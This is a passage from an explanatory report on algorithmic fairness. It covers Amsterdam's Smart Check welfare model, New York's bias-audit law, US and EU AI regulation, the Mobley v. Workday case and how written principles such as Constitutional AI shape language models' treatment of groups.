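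The high base rates in these figures probably come from the file of past investigations, more than half of which were labelled "investigation-worthy". Caseworkers normally flagged only around 7% of people, so the figures do not mean that 60% of Amsterdam's non-Dutch applicants make serious mistakes. Caseworkers had selected the people in the file, and the city admitted that the labels involved subjective judgement. If staff judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, part of the difference in base rates reflects that judgement rather than anything the applicants did.

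### Does closing one gap always widen another?

A better model can narrow several gaps at once, as the example of the tax office showed. In a hypothetical case, better data could let Smart Check avoid 20 of the 177 wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants and catch 40 more real problems among Dutch ones. Lighthouse Reports compares choosing a fairness measure to a game of whack-a-mole and claims that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition", but the impossibility theorems don't prove this.

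| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Original model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 4.8 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 13.1 |

Every gap narrows, and nobody who made no mistake is worse off.

Amsterdam's chosen measure is compatible with equal false discovery rates. A model could flag 40% of each group and be wrong about a third of the people it flagged in each. The share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share would then be equal across the groups, despite their different base rates. However, the model would catch 45% of real problems among non-Dutch applicants and 57% among Dutch ones, with false positive rates of 33% and 25% respectively. The city would still have to defend those differences, but it could achieve the first three equalities together.

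### Correcting the model

De Koning's colleagues knew that the city would cancel Smart Check if they could not reduce its bias. They turned to reweighting, which changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose the training data contains 100 people with non-Western nationalities, 60 of whom are labelled "investigation-worthy", and 100 people with Western nationalities, 50 of whom are. Reweighting can make the model learn as though 55 people in each group had the label. Each of the 60 cases then counts as 0.92 of a case, and each of the 50 counts as 1.1. Cases without the label are adjusted in the opposite direction. The model still never receives anyone's nationality, but features that happen to indicate it become less useful for predicting the label.

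On the test data, Amsterdam's reweighting gave people with Western and non-Western nationalities almost the same false positive share. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city had not tried to correct the bias against men, which remained. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew. Among people without errors, the model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents than others, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city did not know this because it had not checked whether applicants had children.

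Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. Equal treatment of migrants as a whole does not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular neighbourhood. Testing every combination of characteristics soon becomes impossible, because the groups get too small to tell bias from chance.

### The live pilot

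Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's own accounts put its start in April. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG*, describes the pilot using the city's final evaluation. Smart Check scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them. Employees worked through a checklist of six questions so that they would not simply follow the score. The city told people about the algorithm on the application form and let them opt out, but nobody did. This is weak evidence that applicants accepted it, since someone who needs an income may worry that opting out will look suspicious.

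The bias seemed to have reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. In its evaluation, however, the city called the bias analysis inconclusive.

The city's caution was reasonable, at least about the gap between men and women. If half of the 408 flags were wrong and half of the applicants were women, a 22% gap would mean that the model wrongly flagged about 112 women and 92 men. An unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large by chance in roughly one pilot out of seven. The pilot therefore did not show either that the model was biased against women or that it was fair.

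Accounts also conflict on how well Smart Check worked. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and Çapkurt reports that the alderman responsible said the same. Lighthouse Reports adds that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

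The project team wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. In early November, de Zwart advised the city to stop, because the model risked automating unequal treatment and its usefulness did not justify that risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed the algorithm "contained enormous bias". The city council agreed to his decision in April 2024.

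### Was stopping a success?

Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* presents the project as a failure despite the city's great efforts. A more favourable reading is that those efforts worked as they should. The city tested the model for bias before using it on real applicants, tested it again during the pilot, and stopped the pilot after a few months. Rotterdam, by contrast, told reporters that it had never run code to check whether its own welfare-fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The reporters found that model biased against women, parents and non-native Dutch speakers.

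When Amsterdam stopped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, so applicants were treated no more fairly than in 2019. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the return to caseworkers "a bit like no decision". The city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. IJmker recalls a colleague suggesting that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people in person.

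The alderman stopped Smart Check because the city could not exclude bias "with certainty". Çapkurt, vice-chair of the privacy commission the city consulted, points out that nobody can, and that the real question is how much bias is acceptable. Amsterdam never set a limit. If it had decided in advance that, for instance, no group's false positive share could exceed another's by more than a fifth, it could have judged the model and the caseworkers by the same rule and worked out how many applications it needed to test.

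The city has since looked for other ways to detect bias among its staff. It promised a report on the subject but has postponed it several times. In 2024, Groot Wassink told councillors in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen* that enforcement staff would add random checks to those based on suspicion, to see whether bias played a role. Complaints are a poor substitute for such checks, because an applicant who notices that an investigator was rude to her still can't tell whether the city investigates people like her too often. Residents made 301 complaints about how the welfare department treated them from 2021 to 2023, but since 2020 the city had registered only four with the word "discrimination" in the description.

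### Could a better method have worked?

Some of Smart Check's faults look fixable. The cut-off was probably too low, because over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy" and far fewer live applications would deserve that label. If the true figures were 50% in training and 7% in the pilot, an application scoring 0.56, just at the cut-off, would have about a 9% chance of needing investigation, not 56%. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have solved this problem by raising the cut-off, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

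A longer pilot would have helped to settle whether the reversal was real. On the same assumptions as before, the city would have needed more than 5,000 applications for a good chance of detecting a 22% gap between women and men. Collecting them at the pilot's pace would have taken 10 to 18 months, so the team's request for 12 months was sensible. But the model would have kept flagging real applicants during that time, and the city would have had to decide whether the knowledge justified the burden on them.

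Smart Check was trained on which applications caseworkers and investigators had found suspicious, and another employee then judged whether each flag was right. If these employees share a prejudice, the model can match their judgements perfectly and score well on every test. More applications labelled the same way would not have fixed this. To check for a shared prejudice, the city would have to investigate a random sample of applications and have several people label each one without knowing who the applicant was. It could also use this sample to see what caseworkers miss.

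### Suspicion and solidarity

The Participation Council would have objected even to a model without these faults. The pilot's figures illustrate its argument about proportion. At a fraud rate of 3%, about 47 of the 1,582 applications would have been fraudulent. The model flagged 408 people, so even if it caught every fraud, about 360 of them, or 88%, would have been innocent of fraud. Some of those people would have made honest mistakes worth correcting, but the city could have corrected them without treating anyone as a suspect.

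Welfare is also one of the main institutions of solidarity in Prainsack and Buyx's sense, in which people take on burdens for others because they recognise that they are alike in some relevant way. Risk scoring uses a different kind of likeness, rating an applicant by how closely her file resembles those of people with whom investigators found fault, whatever she has done herself. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients through a union, feared that such systems would let officials "hide themselves behind digital walls". Van der Vliet and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They were more concerned that benefits lagged behind the cost of living and that recipients had to document every change in their lives. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

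Solidarity allows some checks. The taxpayers who fund welfare may stop supporting it if they think much of the money goes to people who do not qualify, and recipients suffer when the city discovers an error late and demands repayment. Everyone shares the inconvenience when the city checks all applicants' documents in the same way. Singling out some applicants because of what other people did is harder to reconcile with solidarity, though officials could reply that it spares everyone else.

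This objection applies to caseworkers as well as algorithms, because caseworkers also decide whom to suspect. When reporters asked van der Vliet about discrimination in the old process, she said the council had always complained about it. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asks why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. The council could answer that it wanted people treated with less suspicion, whether by staff or by an algorithm.

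A committee of at most 15 people cannot speak for all of the roughly 35,000 people on welfare in Amsterdam, some of whom might have accepted a model that halved the number of investigations. The city did not give them another formal body to speak through. In January 2024 it abolished the Participation Council. The decision cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and does not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). The city said it would prepare a replacement and consult organisations representing welfare recipients in the meantime.

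### Sweden, France and Dutch student finance

Other agencies faced questions about bias after their systems were in use. Sweden's social insurance agency suspended a model that selected benefit claims for investigation after journalists reported that it disproportionately picked out women and people with foreign backgrounds. France's family benefits agency, CNAF, has an ethics committee, but the agency confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its scoring model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking CNAF to court, claiming that the model discriminated against people with low incomes or disabilities. Without figures by group, the committee would have little basis for disputing that claim.

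The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to decide which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. In 2023 reporters found that the profile disproportionately flagged students with a migration background. The government later apologised, repaid fines and compensated students, as Cursor's *State Commission* recounts. DUO is now developing a new system, and the education minister says outsiders will review it before it is used. Amsterdam's early tests may have saved the city from paying similar compensation, since only the people who applied during the pilot faced any consequences.

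### The call to end profiling

*Principes voor profilering* (2026), by the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, went further than Amsterdam had. The commission, set up after the childcare benefits scandal, called on the Dutch government to stop all its current data-driven profiling, meaning the selection of people for checks by characteristics or behaviour found in data. It argued that profiling often leads to discrimination, that the law does not limit it enough, and that agencies present it as a technical matter when it is a choice about how to treat citizens. It recommended that agencies check people at random or check everyone instead. If the government insists on profiling, the commission said, it should have to show that there are no direct or indirect discriminatory effects.

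Random checks have a real advantage in fairness, because everyone faces the same chance of selection and being chosen implies no accusation. The computer scientist Sennay Ghebreab, who co-chaired the commission's work on profiling, told the University of Amsterdam that research shows random sampling to be at least as effective as profiling. (He also directs a laboratory that Amsterdam says it consulted about Smart Check.)

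That claim is doubtful for a programme like Amsterdam's. If 7% of applications deserved investigation, the city would have to check about 1,430 at random to find 100 of them. If it chose suspicious cases and was wrong two times out of three, it would need to check only 300. Random selection would therefore send many more blameless people to investigators for each problem found. Random selection makes more sense for a light check, such as asking for one more document, than for an unannounced home visit. The commission is more convincing when it says that agencies often have no evidence that profiling works, and a random sample is one of the best ways to get that evidence.

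The government has not yet decided what to do. In June 2026, member of parliament Beckerman asked it to carry out the commission's recommendations on profiling (Beckerman, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, 2026). In July, the interior minister sent the commission only a provisional reply (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). He said the cabinet would respond to the profiling report and the commission's final report together, but gave no date.

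The same letter sets out his plans for the discrimination test, the commission's proposed procedure for checking whether a public service treats groups unequally. A project team will spend four years helping organisations run the test, in the hope that as many as possible will eventually run it themselves. The letter offers them guidance and training sessions but does not require any of them to run it.

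## What changed when fairness principles became law?

The Dutch discrimination test is voluntary, so an agency that expects a bad result can decline to run it. A law can remove that choice. Legislators have written fairness into law in three main ways:

- disclosure laws require an organisation to reveal that it uses a system, how the system works or how it treats different groups;
- preventive laws require it to take steps against discrimination before the system harms anyone;
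- liability laws make it answer for discrimination afterwards, to the people affected or to a regulator.

Suppose an employer uses the shortlisting tool that picked 50% of men and 32.5% of women, an impact ratio of 0.65. A disclosure law might make the employer publish the ratio but let it keep using the tool unchanged. A preventive law would make the employer look for the cause of the gap and address it. A liability law would not require the employer to measure anything, but a woman the tool rejected could sue and make the employer justify the gap.

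### New York's bias audits

The main test of disclosure is New York City's Local Law 144, which passed in late 2021 and took effect in July 2023. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). The law covers "automated employment decision tools", which are software that scores or sorts people for hiring or promotion and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer that uses one must pay an independent auditor to test it every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the tool.

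The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that only produces scores, the ratio compares the share of each group scoring above the median, a cutoff that may have little to do with how the employer uses the scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1, meaning equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43.

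Local Law 144 sets no limit on disparity. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as fully as one whose tool has a ratio of 1, provided it publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply, but this one does not require anyone to fix a tool that does badly. Its supporters expected that once the figures were public, applicants would avoid employers with poor ones, and employers would demand fairer tools from software companies. They expected fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day to ensure that the audits continued.

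For this plan to work, applicants have to find the audit, understand it and have somewhere better to apply. They can request a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. They also learn nothing about the human recruiters who might assess them instead, and who may be more biased than the tool.

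### Why a missing audit proves so little

In late 2023, about four months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell University students searched online for audits and notices from 391 employers. They spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might, and did not know which employers used a tool that the law covers. Wright and colleagues checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed. Together they found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

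Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing document, so we can't conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. The second column below shows how the terms of the law apply to each reason.

| Possible reason | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
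| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done but will not publish it | Yes, if it is still using the tool |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | No, though this explains only a missing notice |
| It published the document somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the law requires a conspicuous place |

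An outsider usually can't tell which of these applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning a gap in public knowledge, not partial compliance. The 18 audits could therefore reflect very high or very low compliance. If only 20 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, 90% of those employers published an audit, but if 200 used one, only 9% published an audit.

Employers have a lot of room to decide that the law does not cover them. Under the city's rules, a tool substantially assists a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law would cover an employer that weights a tool's score at 40% and interviews and references at 30% each. An employer that uses the same tool but weights the score at 33%, interviews at 34% and references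 at 33% would need no audit. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The Cornell study's sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

### What the published audits contain

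Wright and colleagues counted 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published, and only nine were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But employers have a good reason not to publish a low ratio, since anyone who wanted to sue could use it as evidence. The researchers put the maximum city fine at $547,500 a year, and a federal or private lawsuit could cost far more. In a companion study, auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The auditors also said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fall below four-fifths.

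A larger collection of audits gave less favourable results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding every audit they could, and by November 2024 they had 116 from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

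The two results conflict less than they seem to, because one counts ratios and the other counts audits. Nine of 386 ratios were low, or 2.3%. If every ratio independently had that chance of being low, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 37% chance of containing at least one low ratio. The later and larger sample may explain the rest of the difference. A single low ratio is also weak evidence of discrimination when the group is small.

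Missing data makes the figures even harder to interpret. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those who had. An audit might report, for example, that a tool selected 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.9, and that another 200 applicants did not state their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them all, it selected only 37.5% of women, and the ratio falls to 0.75. If 100 were women and 100 were men, and the tool rejected all of those women but selected 50 of the men, the ratio is 0.82.

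Gerchick and colleagues ran both kinds of calculation on the real audits. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 when all the missing applicants were assigned to one group at a time, and 28% when they were divided in the same proportions as the known applicants. These calculations give lower bounds, so they don't estimate how many tools actually fall below 0.8. But they show that an audit reporting a ratio of 0.9 often can't rule out a true ratio below 0.8.

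Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures from tiny samples, but the people left out are mostly Indigenous applicants, who then have no information about how the tools treat people like them.

Some audits contain little or no data from the employer that posted them. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and auditors who lack enough real data may use test data instead, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one of those reports, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so every group would score alike on average whatever the tool did. Software companies still used such audits to advertise. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", though the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group.

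### How the city enforced the law

New York made its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which mostly deals with other matters, responsible for enforcing the law. In June 2025 its head told the city council that the agency was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for this (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency relied mainly on complaints, and she reported that it had not received a significant number.

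Few complaints would be good news if applicants knew when a tool had assessed them and could easily report a problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the agency's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state's auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency. The auditors also repeated the agency's review of 32 published bias audits and found at least 17 possible problems, where the agency had found one.

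The state's 17 are potential violations, and none has been tested in a hearing. Even so, a difference that large suggests the agency was missing problems visible in public documents, and that leaves aside the audits employers never posted. The agency agreed to carry out most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, holding interviews and having the tools demonstrated. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk.

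### Did hiring become fairer?

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination in hiring, increased it or made no difference. Wright and colleagues reach this conclusion, and later studies give no reason to revise it. To find out, researchers would need hiring data by group from before and after July 2023, so they could compare employers the law covers with similar ones it doesn't. The audits can't supply this data because they begin only when the law does, come from employers willing to publish them, and measure one stage of selection.

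The audits are also hard to track over time. The city keeps no central collection of them, and some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Of the 25 reports that Gerchick and colleagues found for 2023, only 13 had a successor in 2024.

The law did change some behaviour. It created work for a small industry of auditors and made some employers measure something they might otherwise have ignored. One company told the Cornell researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to help by making employers discuss whether they need a tool at all. But if the company's recruiters favour men more than the tool did, its female applicants are now worse off, and no audit will reveal it because the law does not cover decisions made by people. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders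 a study of how these tools affect employees. The study may produce better evidence, although the people with most at stake in a hiring tool are applicants who never become employees.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have given companies that developed or used high-risk AI systems a duty of care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, as well as requiring them to disclose information. The state repealed the act before it took effect. The governor signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, and it applies from 1 January 2027 (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

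The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions, including those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care and public benefits. An organisation must tell people about the tool before using it. If the decision goes against them, the organisation must explain the tool's role and offer a meaningful human review. Developers must give their customers documentation about the tool's data, risks and limitations. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and companies get a chance to correct most unintentional first violations.

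Colorado's law avoids one of the difficulties New York had. It covers scores that materially influence a decision, and a score with a weight of 33% can do that even if interviews count for slightly more. An employer would therefore find it harder to escape the law by adjusting the weights. But the law excludes technology for preventing fraud, so a model like Amsterdam's Smart Check might fall outside it, even though the law covers decisions about benefits.

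Supporters of the repeal can argue that the old duty was too uncertain. When base rates differ between groups, a company can't equalise every measure of fairness, and it can't tell from a general duty to avoid discrimination which gap a court will object to. A large bank can pay lawyers to guess, but a small lender may stop using software, even where the software is fairer than its staff. Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws still apply, and the new act confirms that developers and users can both be liable under them. A refused applicant can also use an explanation and a human review herself.

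Opponents can reply that individual explanations do not reveal discrimination against a group. The bank that approved 60 of 100 applicants from group A and 30 of 100 from group B refused 70 people in group B. Under the new law, all 70 can get an accurate explanation of their own case. If 20 of them ask for a review and the bank reverses three decisions, approvals in group B rise to 33, but none of the 70 has learned about the gap between the groups, and the bank has not had to look for it. The old duty would have given the bank a reason to look. Uncertainty is also normal for duties of care. No statute lists everything a careful driver must do, and courts have worked it out case by case.

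The opponents have the better argument on preventing discrimination, because reviewing one refusal can't replace comparing two groups. We don't know whether the old act would have succeeded, since Colorado repealed the duty before anybody could find out. Companies might have responded with paperwork, as employers did with earlier discrimination laws.

Other states are also favouring disclosure. According to the Washington Legal Foundation, Connecticut's SB5, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, requires detailed notices but not bias audits, and legislators dropped an earlier requirement to tell people the main reasons for an unfavourable decision.

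### The European Union's postponed duties

The most ambitious preventive law still in force is the EU's AI Act, but as of December 2026 its main duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Less than a month before that date, the EU adopted an amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reason given in the amendment was delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

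Once the duties apply, developers of high-risk systems will have to check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and prevent or correct them. Before first using such a system, some users will also have to assess how it could affect people's rights. The commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council* explains that this fundamental rights impact assessment is required of public authorities and of organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. An ordinary private employer with a hiring tool does not need one. The requirement is in the same postponed part of the act, so it too starts in December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment keeps the requirement but lets organisations reuse parts of their data protection assessments, and requires the EU's AI Office to draw up a questionnaire for them.

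The postponement will last longer for many existing systems. If a company puts a hiring tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the duties will not apply to it until the company significantly changes the design, and the company can keep selling new copies in the meantime. This gives developers a reason not to redesign an old tool to make it fairer, because doing so may bring it under the full set of duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

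European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, which a bank needs to test its model for ethnic bias. Since July 2026, the act has let developers and users of all kinds of AI systems process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct serious bias. They may do so only if other data would not work, and they must restrict access and delete the data afterwards. The provision "does not create any obligation" for most of these organisations to look for bias, so a bank can still choose not to test for it.

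The EU therefore has no results yet to show whether preventive duties work. The delay is evidence that such duties need a lot of preparation. A rule requiring developers to correct bias is hard to apply until somebody has written down how to measure bias and appointed an authority to check compliance.

### Federal retreat and the Illinois rules

American discrimination law has long let people challenge practices that look neutral but have unequal effects, known as disparate impact. Most complaints about hiring algorithms would reach a court this way. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC's plan to rescind its part of the 1978 guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, follows the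 same policy.

An executive order can direct federal agencies but can't repeal a statute, so applicants can still sue. They now have to do so with little help from those agencies, which can investigate an employer's records. Without such an investigation, an applicant usually knows only that she was rejected. The federal retreat may also have weakened one reason to hide a bad bias audit in New York, since a federal investigation is now less likely to follow. Private lawsuits remain a risk, though, and no study has tested whether employers have become more willing to publish their audits.

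Illinois has moved in the opposite direction. Since 1 January 2026, an employer there violates state civil rights law if its use of AI in employment decisions has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend it. The law also bans employers from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group and requires them to tell employees when they use AI in these decisions. It covers almost any business with at least one employee in the state for 20 weeks of the year, and its definition of AI includes generative AI.

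The Illinois law does not require an audit or name a measure of fairness, so an employer may first learn of a problem when somebody sues. Its ban on zip codes is unusually specific, but other data can reveal much the same information. The state also has not settled what the notices must say, and the Washington Legal Foundation reports that rulemaking had been postponed as of 16 June 2026. The law could hardly have produced good evidence about hiring in its first year.

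### Mobley v. Workday

The most important test of liability is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that its AI tools discriminated against him and others by race, age and disability. Workday argued that employers make the hiring decisions, which raised the question of whether a software company can be liable at all. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), the court ruled that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But the court said Workday could count as the employers' agent if they had delegated to it their usual job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others.

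This matters because Local Law 144 places its duties only on employers, who often can't examine how the tools they rent work. A single lawsuit against a developer can cover decisions by thousands of employers. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 can join. She reasoned that the applicants share the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older people, regardless of how much weight each employer gave its recommendations.

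In March 2026, HR Dive reported, Lin held that the federal law against age discrimination protects job applicants as well as employees, but dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim and some California-law claims against Workday. On 22 June she allowed amended California discrimination claims to proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). In the latest ruling in the public case reports, on 6 July, Lin's court refused to let Workday immediately appeal the dispute over age-related disparate impact, because an appeal would not advance the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

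Three years after Mobley sued, these rulings address who can be sued and under which laws, but not whether Workday's tools discriminate. In an earlier case, iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to settle the EEOC's claim that its software had rejected older applicants. But that software screened them all out automatically, which is far easier to prove than a statistical gap in a complicated model. Outside hiring, a settlement with Meta over its advertising system went further and set targets for results.

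### Who gets to see the test results

Liability can discourage disclosure. An organisation that tests its tool creates evidence that its opponents could use, so it may prefer not to test, or to keep the results private. In Mobley's case, Workday kept its bias-testing data private through attorney-client privilege. A magistrate judge refused in May 2026 to make the company hand over the data, because its lawyers had curated the data and used the results, as Maatman and colleagues report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (2026). A defender of this rule can argue that companies would test less if every bad result could be used in court. But the rule also keeps the results from the people with the strongest interest in them, who have to work out any disparity from whatever applicant data the court lets them have.

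Lawmakers could change these incentives. Wright and colleagues suggest that employers are less open because they have no safe harbour, meaning protection from lawsuits if they publish their audits. But full protection would let an employer publish 0.65 every year and leave rejected women with no remedy, so a sensible version would protect only employers that fix the problem within a set time. Connecticut has taken a milder approach. From 2027, its courts and human rights commission may consider bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers a reason to test and to keep the results. The EU will let national equality bodies obtain documents about high-risk systems through the authorities that supervise the act, so some outsiders will be able to examine them even if the public can't.

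Wright and colleagues also propose a minimum impact ratio, even if it is a blunt measure, and a law that covers every tool of a given kind, however much weight an employer claims to give it. A minimum would stop an employer from publishing a ratio of 0.65 and doing nothing, but it would not ensure that women benefit. If the employer had shortlisted 325 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men, it could reach 0.8 by shortlisting 94 fewer men and no more women. A law with a minimum ratio would therefore also have to require a check on how the employer reached it.

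## Do written principles change how language models treat groups?

Experiments show that written principles change how language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions about different groups. But the effect can disappear when someone adds a few ordinary details to the question. A fairness law or company policy takes effect only through the people who apply it, whereas developers can put a principle directly into a language model and measure what happens. Researchers can submit the same job application with and without the principle, or change only the applicant's name. They can do this less cleanly with a human recruiter, who would remember the first version.

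### Two ways to give a model a principle

The cheaper way to apply a principle is to put it in the prompt, the text that a model receives with each request. To write an answer, a language model repeatedly calculates how probable each possible next word is, given all the text so far. Suppose an employer's software sends a model an applicant's CV and asks whether to interview her, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 55%. Adding a sentence that forbids discrimination might lower that to 50%. The sentence does not alter the model itself, so it affects only requests that include it.

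The other way is to use the principle in training, which changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced the best-known method in 2022. It is called Constitutional AI, after the written list of principles, or constitution, that it relies on. In outline, it has five steps:

1. Developers give the model a request likely to draw a bad answer, such as whether a bank should trust borrowers from an immigrant neighbourhood.
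2. The model writes an answer, a criticism of that answer based on one of the principles, and a revised answer. The developers train the model on the revisions.
3. The model then writes two answers to each of many further requests. It receives both answers back with a principle, such as an instruction to choose the response that best respects equal treatment, and picks one.
4. The developers use these choices to train a second model, which scores answers by how likely they are to be picked.
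5. They adjust the first model repeatedly so that its answers score higher, a process known as reinforcement learning.

In the bank example, the model should rank an answer that recommends checking each borrower's repayment record above one that generalises about immigrants. After enough comparisons, it tends to give the first kind of answer even when nobody mentions the principle. But the model makes the comparisons itself, so if it applies "equal treatment" wrongly in the third step, the error carries over into the finished model.

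Anthropic still trains Claude on a constitution. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*, Claude uses it to write training conversations and rank possible responses. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) considers this more transparent than relying on the choices of paid raters, because the public can read and debate the principles. But people can't tell from reading a principle how it affected the model. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any specific principle. It also cites earlier work in which a few general principles produced a fairly harmless assistant, while specific ones gave finer control over its behaviour. A general principle may therefore stop a model from insulting immigrants without changing how it ranks their CVs.

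### Instructions not to discriminate

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested instructions on Claude 2.0, which their employer, Anthropic, has long since replaced. They used a language model to write 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage, order a medical test or offer someone a job. "Yes" was always the better result for the person. They then filled in every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic categories, which gave 135 profiles for each decision and 9,450 questions in total. Nothing else in a question changed, so any consistent difference in the answers came from age, gender or race.

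The researchers measured these differences in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of "yes" and the probability of "no". A trait's discrimination score is the amount the trait adds to the log odds, compared with a baseline of a white man aged 60. If the baseline applicant has a 50% chance of a "yes", a trait with a score of 1 raises the chance to 73%. If he has a 90% chance, the same trait raises it to 96%.

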